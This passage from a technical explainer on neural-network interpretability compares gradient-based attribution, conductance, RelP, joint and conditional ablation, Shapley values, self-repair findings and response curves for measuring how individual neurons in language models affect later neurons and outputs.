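2. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
3. For each neuron, compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. The difference estimates the neuron's own effect.
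4. Use a statistical test to find a size that, at a chosen confidence level, no missed neuron's effect exceeds.

The same runs are used for all the neurons, so this takes much less compute than testing them one by one. The bound depends on the effects being roughly additive. That may be a fair assumption for thousands of neurons with tiny effects, but it is less safe where neurons interact, as the attention heads for indirect object identification do.

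### How large the errors are

A Taylor estimate can include a further term:

change in target ≈ slope × Δ + ½ × curvature × Δ²

where Δ is the change in the source, s' − s, and the curvature is how fast the slope itself changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the second term is usually the main part of the error, and that the curvature comes mostly from the network after the patched component. They compared it with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, which is much easier to compute. The two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), and correcting the estimates with the local curvature made them far worse.

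An extra backward pass gives the right curvature. Zhang and Wang use it to correct the estimate and to compute a reliability score, which is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were that far off.

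Both tools can fail when the change is large. If B used GELU instead of ReLU, removing A would have a true effect of 2.11, but attribution patching would estimate 3.26. The reliability score is only 0.15 despite this error, and the correction raises the estimate to 3.74 because the curvature at a = 2 has the wrong sign. In a real model, Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that the correction increased the average error on the five most important components for indirect object identification from 22 to 47 percent of the range of true effects. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18 percent.

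For neurons, the uncorrected estimates may already be fairly good. The correction reduced errors by 56 to 67 percent when Zhang and Wang patched pre-activations, but by only 2 to 7 percent when they patched activations. They attribute the small gain to the fact that the network responds almost linearly to a single neuron's activation, which leaves little curvature to correct.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested this on a larger scale, with up to 14,336 neurons per layer in Gemma-2-9B. They measured the total error of the estimates as a share of the total size of the true effects. On a grammar task, replacing the 32 largest estimates with real measurements brought the error below 1 percent. Reaching that level took 2,416 measurements for indirect object identification and 5,664 for factual questions. Most of the error can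 therefore come from a few neurons with large effects, but this depends on the task.

The remaining errors on a single prompt also tend to have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured a small representative sample of neurons and shifted the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Because every unmeasured neuron gets the same shift, the method improves the list as a whole but provides little information about any one neuron.

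These experiments replaced activations with values from a contrasting prompt, which often changes a neuron less than setting it to zero does. They also measured effects on the model's output rather than on an internal neuron. An internal neuron has its own activation function, and the estimate can easily miss the bend in that function, as it does for B.

### Integrated gradients, conductance and internal influence

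Attribution patching uses the slope at a single point. Integrated gradients, a method first developed to measure the importance of input features such as pixels, averages the slope along a path. For one source neuron, the path runs from the replacement value s' to the actual activation s:

integrated gradient = (s − s') × average slope between s' and s

For B, the slope is 0 while a is below 2/3 and 1.5 from there to 2. The average slope over the path from 0 to 2 is 1.5 × (4/3)/2 = 1. Multiplying this by the change in a, which is 2, gives 2, which equals the true effect. In practice, researchers evaluate the slope at a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.2 to 2, seven lie above 2/3, and the estimate is 2.1. With a single point at a = 2, the method is the same as attribution patching and gives 3.

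The exact version gives the true effect because adding up a function's slope along a path always gives the total change in the function. Integrating over one neuron therefore gives the same number as intervening on it, but the intervention needs only one run, while the integral needs a forward and a backward pass for each point sampled along the path. Zhang and Wang estimate that applying the method separately to each attention head, with ten points, would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task in a model with 8 billion parameters. Integration saves work only if many neurons share a path, and then a neuron's score is no longer the effect of changing that neuron alone.

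Conductance is a version with a shared path. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, move the network's input gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Every neuron changes along the way. At each small step, they multiply the target's slope with respect to the source by the amount the source has just moved:

conductance = sum over steps of (slope at the step) × (change in s during the step)

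The original formula tracked every input feature separately and was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that that formula equals this simpler sum when the steps are small enough.

To apply conductance to target E, suppose a single input p rises from 0 to 1 and sets a = 2p and u = 0.5p, so that p = 1 gives context 1. E rises with a + u until it reaches its cap at p = 0.8. By then A has risen by 1.6 and U by 0.4, and these are their conductances. They add up to 2, the total change in E. The conductances in any layer add up to the target's total change, a property called completeness. In context 1, however, setting A to zero lowers E by 1.5, while setting U to zero doesn't change it. U still has a conductance of 0.4 because conductance divides the target's change among the neurons that moved together.

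Internal influence leaves out the change in the source altogether. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define it as the average slope over a chosen set of inputs:

internal influence = average over inputs x of (slope of t with respect to s at x)

For a single input this is just the gradient. For A and C over the two contexts it is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

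| Measure | What changes | What stays fixed | Score of A on E, context 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Nothing, it uses the slope at the actual state | The input and all activations | 0 |
| Integrated gradients on one neuron | A, and the neurons it affects | The input and U | 1.5 |
| Conductance | The input, and every neuron with it | Only the weights | 1.6 |
| Internal influence | Which input the slope comes from | All activations on each input | 0 |

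Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a neuron outputs −1 and the next unit copies it. The internal influence is +1 because raising the neuron's activation would raise the output. Conductance is −1 because the neuron's actual activation lowered the output from 0 to −1. Both values are correct, but only conductance has the same sign as the difference the neuron makes to the output compared with removing it.

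Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores with the results of removing filters one at a time from an image network. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places. For each score, they used the ten filters it ranked highest on each of 100 images.

| Score | Correlation with the effect of removal |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
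| Internal influence | 0.49 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 |

They regard the first result as partly an artefact, because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. That is a fair objection if the aim is to divide credit for a prediction, but removing one unit at a time is the right test for measuring the effect of changing one neuron. On that test, the simplest gradient score did best and activation alone was almost useless.

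### Freezing the nonlinear parts

RelP, short for relevance patching, makes the backward pass treat the network as if it were linear on the given input. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced it, and Arora and colleagues, who had developed the same method independently, applied it to individual neurons. The forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass, some quantities become constants:

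- The normalisation divisor and the attention weights keep their values from the normal run, as they do when researchers split a pre-activation into contributions.
- Swish multiplies z by 1/(1 + e^−z), and that factor becomes a constant. GELU's factor Φ(z) gets the same treatment.
- Where a gated neuron multiplies two sums, each sum receives half of the gradient. Otherwise both would get credit for the whole product, and the scores would add up to twice the neuron's activation.

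The slopes can differ considerably from ordinary gradients. At z = −2, the true slope of Swish is about −0.09, because the function dips slightly before it rises, while the frozen factor is +0.12. The true slope is correct for a tiny change in z, but it has the wrong sign for an increase from −2 to 1, which raises the output. A deep network multiplies many such local slopes together, which is one reason gradients become noisy.

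Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real activation patching on indirect object identification. For the outputs of feedforward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. The near-zero correlation is consistent with the good results for neurons in Gemma, because patching a whole block's output changes the residual stream much more than patching one neuron's activation. Kramár and colleagues had already suggested that gradient estimates work better for smaller components.

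### Scores from one neuron to another

For a source s and a target t, with zero as the replacement value, the score that Arora and colleagues use is

RelP(s→t) = s × (slope of t with respect to s in the frozen network)

To draw a diagram of how a model reaches its answer, they also need to know how much a connection matters for the output. They divide the score by the target's activation and multiply by the target's own score on the output:

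flow(s→t) = [RelP(s→t) / t] × RelP(t→output)

Dividing by the target's activation turns the score into a share of that activation. A gated neuron can have a negative activation, and the division makes the share positive when the contribution and the activation have the same sign. If a source contributes −0.6 to a target whose activation is −2, its share is +0.3.

In the example network, suppose D is the output. The frozen factor of an active ReLU is 1, so A's score on B is 2 × 1.5 = 3. B's activation is 2, so A's share of it is 150 percent, and B's bias of −1 contributes −50 percent. B's score on D is 2 × (−1) = −2, so the flow from A through B to D is 1.5 × (−2) = −3. The true indirect effect is only −2 because removing A can't lower B by more than B's whole output, even though A's share of B's input is correct.

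Whether the score estimates a total or a direct effect depends on whether gradients flow through the feedforward blocks between source and target. If they do, the score includes every route and estimates the total effect. For A and D this gives 2 × (1 − 1.5) = −1, while the true total effect is 0. Arora and colleagues can also apply a stop-gradient to these blocks, which makes the backward pass treat their outputs as constants. The score then excludes influence through the neurons in between and estimates only the direct effect. For A and D the slope becomes 1 and the score is 2, which matches the true direct effect.

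With the stop-gradient, the score for an ungated target is the source's contribution to the target's pre-activation multiplied by the frozen factor of the target's activation function. This score is as easy to compute as the contribution and has much the same limits.

### What a frozen network hides

A score computed with a frozen factor doesn't account for neurons switching on or off. In context 1, C is silent, so its factor is 0 and A scores 0, even though raising A from 2 to 3 would bring C's pre-activation to 0.5 and make it active. For the same reason, a source that keeps a ReLU target silent scores 0.

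Scores for gated neurons can be misleading even when the neurons are active. Suppose a neuron has a gate sum of 4 and a second sum of 1, giving an activation of Swish(4) × 1 = 3.93. One source supplies 2 of the gate sum and none of the second sum. Its frozen contribution is 2 × 0.98 = 1.96, which the half rule reduces to 0.98. Removing the source lowers the activation to Swish(2) = 1.76, an effect of 2.17, more than twice the score. The half rule makes the sources' shares add up to the activation, but a source's share is not the amount the activation would fall if that source were removed.

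Like contributions, the frozen scores leave out a source's influence on where later heads attend and on the scale of the stream.

A high score is therefore a reason to run an intervention. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and sorted 23 of them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's top answer, mostly in the way their labels suggested. Scaling the sixth, labelled "state", did not, despite its high attribution scores. It may still have shifted the model's scores for possible answers, but not enough to change the top one. Even so, one could not have told from the attribution scores alone that this group would behave differently from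 the others.

The scores seem useful for making a shortlist, which can save thousands of interventions. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes using RelP to pick candidate neurons in Pythia-1B before testing them causally. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 by RelP, with or without stop-gradients, and among the top 35 by integrated gradients. But RelP had supplied the candidates, so this agreement can't show how many important neurons RelP missed.

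## Redundant causes and compensation

An actual intervention avoids the errors of a gradient estimate, but its result can still be misleading. In context 2 of the example network, A and U both have an activation of 2, and target E computes min(a + u, 2). Setting either neuron to zero leaves E at 2, but setting both to zero lowers E to 0. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would find no effect from either, even though together they produce all of E's output.

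### The argument from a zero effect

It is tempting to conclude that A has no part in producing E's output. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. A researcher replaced A's activation, and E did not change.
2. If replacing A's activation does not change E, then E does not depend on A on this input.
3. If E does not depend on A on this input, then A is not a cause of E's value.

Premise 1 is true in context 2. Premise 2 can fail if the replacement value is too close to the actual one. In context 1, where U's activation is 0.5, replacing A's activation with 1.5 leaves E at 2, but replacing it with zero lowers E to 0.5. But in context 2, U alone brings the sum up to the cap, so no replacement value of zero or more changes E.

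So premise 3 is the false one. If it were true, the same reasoning would show that U is not a cause either, and nothing would explain why E outputs 2 instead of 0.

Under premise 3, something is a cause exactly when the outcome would not have happened without it. Philosophers and lawyers call this the but-for test. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, finds the test hard to fault when it identifies a cause but objects that it identifies too few. Andreas and Guenther (2022) point out that theories in the tradition of David Lewis take this kind of dependence to be sufficient for causation. The argument about A also requires it to be necessary.

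Zero is still the correct measurement of A's effect on E, because the effect is defined as the difference between two runs, but it is a mistake to infer that A contributed nothing.

### Overdetermination, preemption and compensation

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. This is overdetermination, in which both causes act and either would have been enough. If Suzy's rock instead arrives first and Billy's flies through the empty space where the bottle was, this is preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes preemption as a case in which two routes could each have produced the outcome, but only one operates because something blocks the other. In both cases, the bottle would have broken even if Suzy hadn't thrown her rock.

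Target E is overdetermined in context 2. We get preemption if we add a neuron V that computes ReLU(2 − a) and a target F that computes ReLU(a + v). In the normal run a is 2, so V outputs 0 and F outputs 2. Setting A to zero raises V's output to 2, so F still outputs 2.

Compensation means that a change in other neurons offsets an ablation. V compensates for the ablation of A by becoming active. Target D computes ReLU(2 + a − B). B normally lowers D, so it compensates for the ablation of A by becoming less active. The table compares the three targets, with zero as the replacement value.

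| | Target E, context 2 | Target F | Target D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other neuron involved | U | V | B |
| Its activation in the normal run | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Its activation after A is set to zero | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Target, normal run | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Target, A set to zero | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Target, only the other neuron set to zero | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Target, both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Removing A has no effect on any of the three targets. Removing the other neuron as well distinguishes D from E and F. To distinguish E from F, a researcher also has to record the other neuron's activation, because all four values of the target are the same for E and F.

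Mueller applies these distinctions to neural networks. Suppose two neurons each raise a later neuron's activation to about the same level, and that activation barely rises further when both are active. Testing them separately would then suggest that neither matters much. The two neurons might respond to different things, such as geographical terms and political terms, while the later neuron predicts names of countries. They may always be active together on a narrow set of questions, so testing on more varied text can reveal what each contributes.

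Mueller says that in cases of preemption, ordinary ablation would find the active cause and miss only the backup. This is true if the backup is imperfect. With a perfect backup such as V, ablating the active cause A doesn't change the output, so a researcher would miss both.

It is unclear how common overdetermination is. In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model in which several active components each produced the same result. Pruning can remove many of a model's weights with little loss of performance, which suggests much redundancy. But when an effect has several causes, their contributions often add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. Mueller nevertheless rejects the view that the simplicity of a search justifies missing a few components. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case testing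 components one at a time would systematically miss those kinds.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Whether a neuron is necessary or sufficient depends on the input, the outcome and the replacement values. A set of one or more neurons is necessary for an outcome if replacing all its activations together makes the outcome disappear. The set is sufficient if the outcome remains when the researcher keeps its activations at their normal values and replaces those of all the other candidate neurons.

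For E and C, take A and U as the candidates and zero as the replacement value.

| Outcome | Is A necessary? | Is A sufficient? | Is U necessary? | Is U sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 2, context 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| E = 2, context 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| C = 1, context 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary, so it finds both causes of C and neither cause of E in context 2. To test whether a neuron is sufficient, one can start from a run with both neurons at zero and restore one of them. Restoring A alone raises E from 0 to 2 but leaves C at 0. Mueller therefore recommends injecting activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones.

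A necessary set remains necessary if we add neurons that have no influence on the outcome. Minimal sets, which would no longer be necessary if any neuron were removed, are therefore more informative. In context 2, the minimal necessary set for E = 2 consists of A and U.

Legal theorists combine the two ideas in the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. In context 2, A and U both pass because each is sufficient by itself. Dyrkolbotn uses a poisoning example to show that the test has trouble with unequal contributions. Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose and Jane gives him half of one. Jane fails the test because any sufficient set must include Julie's dose, which makes Jane's unnecessary. Most people would accept this if Jane gave 1 percent of a lethal dose, but not if she gave 99 percent, and there is no obvious place to draw the line.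 Dyrkolbotn prefers to ask whether someone made a causal contribution, which Jane did in either case.

Target E in context 1 has the same structure. A's activation of 2 corresponds to a full dose and U's activation of 0.5 to a quarter dose, so U fails the test even though it adds to the sum.

Joseph Halpern's more recent definition of a cause lets the researcher freeze some variables at their actual values. A set of variables is a cause of an outcome if changing all of them, possibly with others frozen, changes the outcome, and changing only some of them would not. By this definition, A and U together are the cause of E = 2 in context 2. A is a cause of F = 2 by itself, because removing A lowers F to 0 when V is frozen at 0. A is also a cause of D's value by itself, because removing A changes D when B is frozen at 2. For F and D, applying Halpern's definition is the same procedure as measuring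 a direct effect.

Halpern's definition excludes Jane from the cause if Julie could have chosen to give no poison, but includes her if Julie's only alternative was half a dose. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason why Jane's status should depend on what else Julie could have done. In a network, the cause similarly depends on the replacement value. If zero replaces A's activation in context 1, E changes even if U stays the same, so U is not part of the cause. If 1.5 replaces it, E changes only if U is also set to zero, so U is part of the cause.

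### Joint ablation, conditional ablation and Shapley values

The most direct remedy is joint ablation, replacing the activations of several neurons at once. For E in context 2, this gives an effect of 2. Choosing the set is difficult because there are so many candidates. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 feedforward neurons, which form about 679 million pairs at a single token position, and the number of larger sets grows exponentially. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. Such a search adds the neuron with the largest effect at each step, which would give no basis for starting with A or U because each has an effect of zero. Joint ablation also gives only one number for the whole set, and ablating a large enough set will damage the network even if its neurons have no common function.

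Conditional ablation measures one neuron's effect after the removal of another. The effect of U on E, given that A is already at zero, is

(E with A at zero) − (E with A and U at zero) = 2 − 0 = 2.

This takes only about one extra run per candidate, but the researcher needs to know what to remove first. If a third neuron could also bring E up to its cap, removing A alone would not reveal U. The order of removal also matters. With U set to zero, A's effect is also 2, so the two conditional effects add up to 4, twice E's entire output. These effects are therefore useful for finding redundancy, but they can't be used as each neuron's share of E's output.

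Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the neurons' joint effect into shares. A neuron's Shapley value is the average amount by which the target falls when that neuron is removed, taken over every possible order of removing the neurons one at a time.

| Order of removal | Fall when A is removed | Fall when U is removed |
|---|---|---|
| A, then U | 0 | 2 |
| U, then A | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

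Each neuron gets a Shapley value of 1, and the two values add up to the joint effect of 2. In context 1, A gets (1.5 + 2)/2 = 1.75 and U gets (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25, so U's contribution counts, but less than A's. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced Shapley values for neurons in *Neuron Shapley* (2020).

Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset of the chosen neurons, which is more than a billion runs for 30 neurons. Sampling random orders takes fewer runs but adds noise. The method also gives equal weight to every order, including those that remove a neuron after most of the others are gone, when the network may be in a state that no input produces. A and V each get 1 for target F, as A and U do for E, although V is silent in the normal run. A Shapley value measures how much a neuron contributes across a range of damaged networks, so V's activation of zero is better evidence of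 what V did on this input.

### Self-repair in language models

In 2022, Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name to the output in indirect object identification. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, then contributed more to the right answer. In 2023, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model also compensated for the removal of earlier layers, and named this the Hydra effect. Researchers now call such responses self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to LayerNorm and part to a few late feedforward neurons, and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

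*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a systematic way to find backups and proves that a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit while the network is intact. Target E illustrates this. Suppose a neuron N, like U, has an activation of 2 in context 2, but has no connection to E. The slope of E is zero with respect to both neurons, and removing either leaves E unchanged, so no score based on these three facts can distinguish them. After A is set to zero, removing U lowers E by 2, while removing N still changes nothing.

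Their score compares each unit's effect in the two situations:

growth = size of effect with the primary units removed − size of effect with them present

The primary units are those whose backups the researcher wants to find. The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in the model's next-token scores, with each token weighted by its normal probability. A candidate's score covers all its interactions with the primary units, however many are involved, without testing every combination.

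Gong and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small, with the three main name-mover heads as the primary units. The task was to find, among the other 141 heads, the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had documented. This took 283 runs of the model over the test prompts, in addition to the normal run.

| Ranking | AUROC for finding the backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
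| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing the primary heads | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two | 0.941 |

The comparison between the two situations seems to matter more than the kind of score, because the same difference taken with gradient scores reached 0.938. The recovery also depended on which heads were removed first. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, gave an average AUROC of about 0.40, which is worse than chance. Even the best ranking placed only four of the eight documented backups in its top eight and about six in its top 20.

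Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, so a method that does the same has an advantage on their labels. To check whether this advantage mattered, Gong and colleagues used only the intact model to define a second set of five backups, choosing heads that attend to the right name and copy it but normally contribute little. The growth score identified these heads with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ordinary ablation.

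This check also shows a limit of the proof. Scores that consider one unit's activation, slope and ablation effect may miss a backup, but an intact model contains other evidence. Ranking heads by how closely their output size tracked that of the name movers reached 0.93 on the original eight. Real backups are also not completely dormant.

Removing the three primary heads lowered the model's margin by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups lowered it by 1.30, whereas the effects of removing each of the eleven heads separately add up to 0.67. Gong and colleagues also removed the primary heads while freezing the backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups' response had been limiting the drop.

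There is less evidence that the score works elsewhere. It correlated positively with an independent measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The main experiments also concern attention heads rather than individual neurons.

### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposed instead that the units that appear to compensate were already responding to the source in the normal run, through fixed weights. Ablation changes their input but not how they respond to it. For example, B lowers D by 2 in the normal run, and removing A ends this suppression without activating any backup.

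To test the idea, the experimenters needed to change a source gradually. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the asserted fact, and defined the dose of a replacement value v as

dose = 2(m − v) / (a' − a)

where a is the source's activation on the current statement, a' is its activation on the partner, and m is the average of the two. A dose of +1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, replacing 3 with zero is a dose of −2. Zero ablation would then do more than remove the difference between the statements. It would push the neuron past its value on the opposite one.

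The experiments covered four models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons had a large influence on the verdict, and swapping their activations reduced the total effect on the verdict by 53 to 57 percent. The experimenters applied different doses to these core neurons and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the right verdict. The units included neurons and comparable directions in the weights of attention heads and feedforward blocks. For 68 of them, the contribution approximately followed a straight line between doses of −1 and +1:

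contribution = baseline + slope × dose

The slope was negative for 52 units, which the paper calls counterweights, so their contribution rose as the core's signal weakened. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B had a slope of −0.73 and a baseline of −0.33 on true statements. According to the fitted line, the neuron lowers the margin for the right verdict by 1.06 in the normal run and by 0.33 at a dose of 0, but raises it by 0.40 at a dose of −1. Someone who compared only the normal run and the swap might conclude that this neuron had become a backup.

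Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5, with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range. A line would have fitted poorly to a neuron that switched on abruptly. But a curve fitted to the same three doses predicted the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5 considerably better, so the results support a smooth and roughly proportional response more than a strictly linear one. The responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The choice of units may also matter, since the experimenters picked ones whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth or falsehood.

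They repeated the experiment on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, with two name mover heads, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they tested showed the linear relationship, all with negative slopes. L10H7, a head that lowers the score of the name it attends to, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13.

### Where the two explanations disagree

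Gong and colleagues describe backups that are dormant until the primary heads fail. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* denies that ablation recruits anything new. In the example network, V fits the first description and B fits the second. When A is removed, the effect of removing V grows from 0 to 2, while the size of the effect of removing B shrinks from 2 to 0. A search for components whose effects grow in size after A is removed would find V but rank B near the bottom.

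But a negative slope does not show whether a unit is a counterweight or a dormant backup. V outputs 2 − a, so its contribution to F also rises in a straight line as A's activation falls, and it would count as a counterweight even though it is silent in the normal run. The dose experiments test whether units respond gradually, which a dormant unit can also do. The name "counterweight" can also suggest that a unit opposes the right answer in the normal run, which need not be true. Gong and colleagues found that the eight documented backups together contributed +0.57 directly to the margin in the intact GPT-2 Small.

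Some of their other results fit the October explanation fairly well. When they scaled down the primary heads' outputs in four equal steps, the average damage from then removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost equal, as expected from a proportional response, although an average over eight heads could hide abrupt changes in individual ones. After the primary heads were removed completely, the documented backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11, while that of the remaining 133 heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39, so about half of the increase came from heads that together had been lowering the margin.

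The two papers also reach different results for one head, L10H6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed the primary heads. In the dose experiment, its slope was −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. These results don't clearly contradict each other, because the first experiment zeroed three heads and measured a direct contribution, while the second changed two heads and measured a total effect.

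Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the two processes separately. They zeroed heads that retrieve the right name, then split the offsetting change into weaker suppression by known suppressor heads, responses of all other components, and normalisation. The table shows results for four sizes of Pythia on 2,000 prompts. The removed contribution is what the zeroed heads had contributed directly to the margin.

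| Model | Removed contribution | Offset by weaker suppression | Offset by other attention heads | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

Feedforward layers and normalisation account for the rest. Weaker suppression produced most of the self-repair in the 410M model and none in the 1B model, where the other heads more than made up for the damage. The release of known suppressors is therefore unlikely to explain self-repair in general. The response of the other heads includes every change in their contributions, gradual or abrupt, so it may not reflect the activation of dormant backups.

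To test how the responses arise, Gupta and colleagues also removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. Suppressor heads still became less suppressive, so they seem to respond directly to the missing signal. The backups' contributions barely changed or fell slightly, so their response to a full ablation must depend on changes elsewhere in the network.

Larger models recovered less of the lost margin, so ablation may understate a component's contribution more in a small model than in a large one. But the backups still mattered at 12B, where freezing the most responsive ones increased the loss by 0.30, even though the net response of all the other heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes may partly cancel in the net figure. A small net response is therefore weak evidence that later components are not compensating, and freezing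 them is a better test.

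## When a graded effect counts as a consequence

Even after allowing for redundancy and compensation, a researcher has to decide when an effect is large enough to matter. Suppose replacing a source neuron's activation lowers a target neuron's activation from 2 to 1.97. Almost any pair of connected neurons in a language model will show some nonzero effect, because the activation functions are smooth and the neurons share a residual stream. If any nonzero effect counts, nearly every neuron affects every neuron downstream of it, and the test is of little use.

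### Response curves

Instead of testing one replacement value, a researcher can try several and record the target's value for each. The result is a response curve. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) does this for attention heads, to check whether an effect found by switching something off is progressive. Its formula, applied to a neuron, is

new activation = s' + α·(s − s')

where s is the normal activation and s' is the ablated one. With α = 1 nothing changes, with α = 0 the ablation is complete, and values above 1 exaggerate whatever the ablation would remove.

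The table shows how the targets in the example network respond as A's activation falls from 2 to 0.

| A's activation | B | C, context 2 | D | E, context 1 | E, context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

B has both a graded range and a threshold. As long as A's activation stays above 2/3, lowering it by 0.5 lowers B's output by 0.75. Below 2/3, B's output is 0, and lowering A's activation further has no effect. Zero ablation gives an effect of 2, but doesn't show that halving A's activation removes three quarters of B's output.

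The curve for D shows that one replacement value may not be enough. Setting A to zero leaves D at 2, but setting A to 1 raises D to 2.5, because B falls faster than A's direct input to D. When A is below 2/3, B can't fall any further, so D drops back to 2 as A goes to zero.

Arora and colleagues measured a response curve for a single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the one with the highest attribution score in a group they had labelled "say a capital". On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25. For each factor, they recorded the probabilities of the capital (Austin), the state (Texas) and the city in the question (Dallas). In most examples, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state by scaling this neuron.

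This is good evidence that a single neuron can matter a great deal, but a neuron picked for its high score is not typical. Multiplication also changes activations unevenly. Doubling adds 4 to an activation of 4 but only 0.1 to an activation of 0.1, and no factor can change an activation of 0.

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, found less orderly curves in Llama 3.2 3B. Their neurons are individual entries in the outputs of attention heads, and the task was to translate English words into French. They used gradients to find the 16 neurons that should most increase the model's score for the correct token. For each neuron in a random sample of these, they calculated the difference between its average activation on prompts with solved examples and on prompts without them. They then changed its activation by various multiples of that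 difference. The score didn't change in proportion to the size of the intervention, and some of the neurons lowered it. When they changed two neurons at once, the score was highest when the interventions on the two had different strengths. One neuron's response curve can therefore change with the state of another, as C's does with the state of U.

### Five yardsticks

To decide whether a change is large, a researcher needs something to compare it with. The table gives five options for this comparison, applied to the effect on B of setting A to zero, where t is the target's normal value and t' is its value under the intervention. For the last row, suppose the network answers "yes" when B is above 1, so that its margin is B − 1.

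| Yardstick | Formula | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw change | t − t' | 2 |
| Change relative to normal variation | (t − t') / standard deviation of t | 1.8 |
| Share of the target's input | source's contribution / target's pre-activation | 3/2 = 150% |
| Switching on or off | is exactly one of t and t' above a cut-off? | Yes, at a cut-off of 0 |
| Flipped answer | is the fall in the margin larger than the normal margin? | Yes, 2 > 1 |

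Raw change can mislead because the scale of a neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. Suppose we multiply B's input weights and bias by ten and divide its output weights by ten. If B uses a ReLU, every later neuron receives the same input as before, but A's effect on B rises from 2 to 20. Raw change is therefore suitable for comparing the effects of several sources on one target, but not for comparing effects on different targets.

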